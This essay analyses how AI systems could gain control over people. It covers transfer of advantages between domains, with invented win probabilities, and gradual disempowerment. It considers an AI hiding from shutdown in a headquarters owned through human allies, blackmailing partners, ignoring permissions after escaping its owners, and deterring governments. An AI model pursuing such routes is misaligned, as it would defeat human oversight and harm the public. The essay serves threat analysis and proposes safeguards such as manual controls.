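A mountain pass gives an army much less protection if the enemy can march around it, land troops behind it or bribe someone to open the gate. Similarly, an AI system that is strong on computer networks but can't repair a turbine might find ways around that weakness. It might avoid contests that depend on turbines, use its computer skills to earn money and hire mechanics, or wait while people redesign power stations for machines to run.

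### Choosing where to compete

Suppose that AI systems and people compete in five environments, and that the AI systems have these invented chances of winning.

| Environment | Chance at first | Chance after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Computer networks | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Earning money online | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Persuading important people | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Keeping machines running without human help | 0.2 | 0.5 |
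| Armed force | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the outcomes are independent and any one victory is enough for control, AI systems fail only by losing everywhere. At first, their chance of taking control is

1 − (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 99.9%

If they have to win in all five environments, it is

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 1%

Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still give very different chances of takeover, because they disagree about which environments are pivotal. Someone who thinks AI systems need an advantage in only the top three would put the chance at about 51%.

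The outcomes would probably not be independent, since a system that does well in one environment tends to do well in others. In the extreme case, AI systems that won in a hard environment would always win in the easier ones too. Their chance of winning everywhere would then be 10%, their chance in the hardest environment, and their chance of winning somewhere would be 95%, their chance in the easiest. This gap is smaller than it would be if the outcomes were independent, but still very large.

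Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power, such as money and useful technology, and asks whether this would disempower people. It makes sense to ask this separately, because an attacker who can choose where a contest starts often can't control where it ends. A fraudster abroad may empty a bank account without meeting anyone, but the police can still arrest the accomplice who collects the cash. Similarly, an AI system's victory on computer networks is incomplete as long as people can unplug the machines.

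Mass persuasion might end the contest in every environment, because soldiers and technicians who had changed sides would not resist. Requiring victory in all five environments is also too strict, because AI systems would not need their own repair robots if people kept working for them, or need to defeat an army that obeyed them.

### Money, allies and new technology

Transfer can make up for a weakness. In the table, it raises the two lowest chances to 0.5 and 0.3, so the chance of winning everywhere becomes

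0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 8%

This is 7.5 times the original figure, although the AI systems are no better at what they already did well. Bostrom's argument that one superpower could be used to gain all the others works only if advantages carry over much better than this.

Money is the most familiar way to carry an advantage from one environment to another. Someone who can't mend a boiler can pay a plumber, and an AI system with ten million dollars could likewise pay people to do what it can't. But it would need human names on its contracts and bank accounts. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky imagines human allies buying property for an "AI headquarters", where AI systems could run servers and factories without the risk of a shutdown. Because people would officially own the headquarters, the authorities might not notice anything wrong.

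The same arrangement would make the allies the legal owners. If one of them sold the servers and kept the money, an AI system in hiding could not realistically sue. It might use blackmail or pay in instalments, as criminals do, but it would still lose some money to dishonest partners.

Karnofsky also suggests that a headquarters could become dangerous enough for governments to hesitate before attacking it, as they do with many small countries. If so, AI systems would only need enough military strength to deter an attack, which is much less than they would need to defeat the world's armies.

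Allies can bring skills and equipment that money can't easily buy, and winning some allies can make it easier to win more. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one reader compares conquest to an epidemic because, once an advantage passes a certain threshold, the size of the conquest depends mainly on how much there is to conquer. The richest people are good enough to stay in charge of companies that can grow to the size of the world economy, though they are not a million times as clever or hard-working as everyone else.

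Suppose an AI system repeatedly spends all its resources on allies and machines, and each round returns *r* times what it spent. If *r* is 1.1, its resources grow almost a hundredfold in 48 rounds. If *r* is 0.9, they shrink to less than 1% of the original amount. A system could therefore waste a lot of its resources and still grow, as long as each round returned more than it spent.

But *r* would probably not stay constant. Another reader points out that nobody has ever owned all the money in the world, although having money makes it easier to get more. The best opportunities run out, and rivals notice. An AI system that grew quickly while small might slow down once governments saw it as a threat.

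Skill at designing technology can become an advantage in war. Kokotajlo gives the example of a rifle that has a camera and fires only when the bullet will hit its target. Soldiers could hold it around a corner without exposing themselves. This is a modest improvement on existing rifles, but Kokotajlo thinks it could be a large advantage in battle. Someone would still have to manufacture the rifles and persuade soldiers to carry them.

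### What gets lost on the way

Software development gives some of the best evidence on how much of an advantage carries over from one stage of work to the next. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

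| What developers produced | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and the extra releases may not have been much use to anyone. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps on four large marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether customers hadn't found them.

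Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. People still review the code and decide what to release, and AI output is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort. A simplified version of their model, with invented equal weights for code and review, gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

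Code, review and output all start at 1.

| Code | Review | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

If review stays the same, even unlimited code raises output by only 26%. An AI system that could design a thousand weapons a day might likewise gain very little from this ability if a single workshop had to build and test them.

Part of the loss comes from permissions rather than ability. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the agents that work alone can't release software directly because their designers didn't allow it. A system that had escaped its owners could ignore that restriction, though it would still have to find users.

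Science shows a similar pattern. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who believed AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, so the sample may contain too many frequent AI users.

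Among scientists who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking what the AI produced. To check a prediction about a protein, a biologist may have to make the protein and test it in a living system. Hall quotes the Stanford scientist James Zou, who says that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

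The backlog can grow without science slowing down. Laboratories may be running as many experiments as before while ideas arrive even faster, and a longer list lets scientists choose more promising ideas to test. But the survey does not support the view that an advantage in thinking turns quickly into an equal advantage in physical technology. An AI system that had to keep its experiments secret would presumably lose even more time.

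### Whether the bottlenecks will last

One reply is that AI will automate the bottlenecks too. Demirer expects AI to be able to handle many of them, except where a process depends on technical or institutional knowledge. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. These scientists had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists.

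In the simplified model, output is 1.26 with ten times as much code and no change in review. If AI then makes review ten times as productive, output jumps to 10. Progress can therefore look disappointing for years and then speed up suddenly when the last important bottleneck disappears. Steamboats and quinine together had a similar effect on European conquest. The 30% rise in releases is good evidence about 2026 but poor evidence about how large the rise will be once AI can do the reviewing.

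Some bottlenecks will be harder to remove. AI could write, review and release a million apps, but people would have no more hours in the day to use them. This limits how much an AI system could earn from customers. It would not limit a system building drones for its own use, though that system would need metal, electricity and a factory. How much of an advantage is lost between environments therefore depends on the route the system takes, and it would presumably look for the one that depends on the fewest human decisions.

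### Changing the environment

Beavers are slow on land, where wolves can catch them, but they swim well. A beaver that dams a stream makes a pond where it is much harder to catch. Biologists call it niche construction when an organism changes its surroundings in ways that affect which traits help it survive. The beaver is still slow on land, but it spends more of its time in water, where that doesn't matter.

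Wheat is a closer comparison with AI because people changed its environment to suit it. Wheat can't clear a forest, and trees would soon shade it out, but people cut down the trees because they wanted bread. Wheat now covers more land than any other crop. We could not stop growing grain without mass starvation, even though wheat doesn't control us.

People are already changing workplaces to suit machines. Engineers at Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, put coded stickers on warehouse floors for robots to read and built shelves that robots could lift from below, so the robots did not need to be able to find their way around an ordinary warehouse. If data centres changed in the same way, AI systems might be able to maintain them long before robots had hands as good as ours. Demirer's advice to companies is also a kind of niche construction, since it includes making teams smaller and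 reorganizing work that firms designed before AI.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that changes like these could end human control without any attack. On their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. They expect companies and governments to replace people with AI in one role after another, because AI will do the work better or more cheaply. As this happens, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests, and people will have less power to correct them. Changes in one area would speed up changes in the others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could press governments for laws that suited AI.

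In this scenario, AI systems only need to be better or cheaper than people at ordinary work in many environments. They don't need to want control or be good at fighting, hiding or planning a takeover. Managers and officials transfer the advantage themselves by deciding to bring AI into new environments.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If these teams outperform people working alone, they may take over important work even if the AI has distorted the human members' judgement, and a person would still seem to be in charge of each team.

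David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, puts the political argument bluntly in an interview with Wilbin. He says Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because the states needed them, and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* highlights a similar point about culture. Until now, a culture has had to keep its people productive, and therefore alive. If machines did all the work, a culture could spread even if it was very bad for people.

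*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, compares this future to states that rely on oil money and have little need of their citizens' work. It mentions Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is clearly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are much better off, although neither country is a democracy. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but has remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that the order of events matters. This supports the paper's recommendation that governments pass the tax early, while they still depend on workers.

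### How far this has gone

Some kinds of work have changed much more than others. Demirer and colleagues describe software as by far the most advanced application of generative AI to date. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use AI more than people in most other occupations do, and that nearly half of the scientists they surveyed used it every day. But scientists are still involved in carrying out research. Liao and colleagues analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 scientists. They found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and that scientists, on average, asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests.

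Figures on how often people use AI don't show how much they depend on it. A firm that uses a chatbot every day to improve its emails would count the same as one that could not pay its staff without AI, although the second firm has handed over much more to AI. Heavy use of AI by software companies also affects other industries, because these companies supply programs that hospitals, banks and power companies depend on.

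### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it. People who lose their jobs or independence often resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single permanent global outcome less likely.

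Jedlička is right that people would probably resist, but the examples are not very encouraging. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička partly admits. Hollywood writers did better in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI, but the studios needed writers. A strike puts much less pressure on an employer when nobody needs the strikers' work, so resistance would be most effective early, when the danger is least obvious. Duvenaud adds that countries that spend heavily on protecting their citizens may be at a disadvantage against countries that do not.

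*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But people can keep a formal power without being able to use it. The British monarch still has to approve every new law, but no monarch has refused since 1708. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out that people could remain numerous and prosperous while losing any real influence over the future.

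A harder objection to Kulveit's argument is that a small number of people might keep power. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, shareholders or rulers would receive most of the benefits, even if everyone else became powerless. That would be terrible for most people, but AI would not be in control. Modern shareholders rarely know much about how their companies work, yet they still collect the profits. AI systems would end up in control only if the owners lost their power too, which could happen if they relied on AI for all their information and so approved whatever it recommended.

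### What people could keep, and what it would cost

People already delegate many decisions without losing control. A taxi passenger doesn't drive but can still ask to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. So people might be able to hand over most work safely, as long as they could take back the parts that mattered.

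In December 2015, hackers cut off the electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. The hackers had the advantage on the computer network, but the crews could respond at the substations, where hacking was no help. They could not have done this if the breakers had worked only by computer, or if nobody had known how to close them by hand.

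Keeping people in every process would greatly reduce output once AI could do their work. In the simplified model of software development, human review sacrifices almost no output while AI can't do the reviewing. Once AI could make both stages ten times as productive, a company that kept human review would produce 1.26 times its original output instead of 10 times, a loss of almost 90%. Few companies would accept this if their competitors did not, and few governments would accept it across a whole economy.

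Keeping people only in pivotal environments would be much cheaper. A country could let AI write nearly all its software and still require manual switches in power stations, human approval for very large payments, and soldiers who can refuse orders. These people would need enough independent information and time to disagree with an AI system, or their approval would mean as little as the monarch's. The country would also have to pay crews to practise work that machines normally do better. This practice would look like a waste of money in most years, but it would be much harder to restart once the last people who knew the work had retired.
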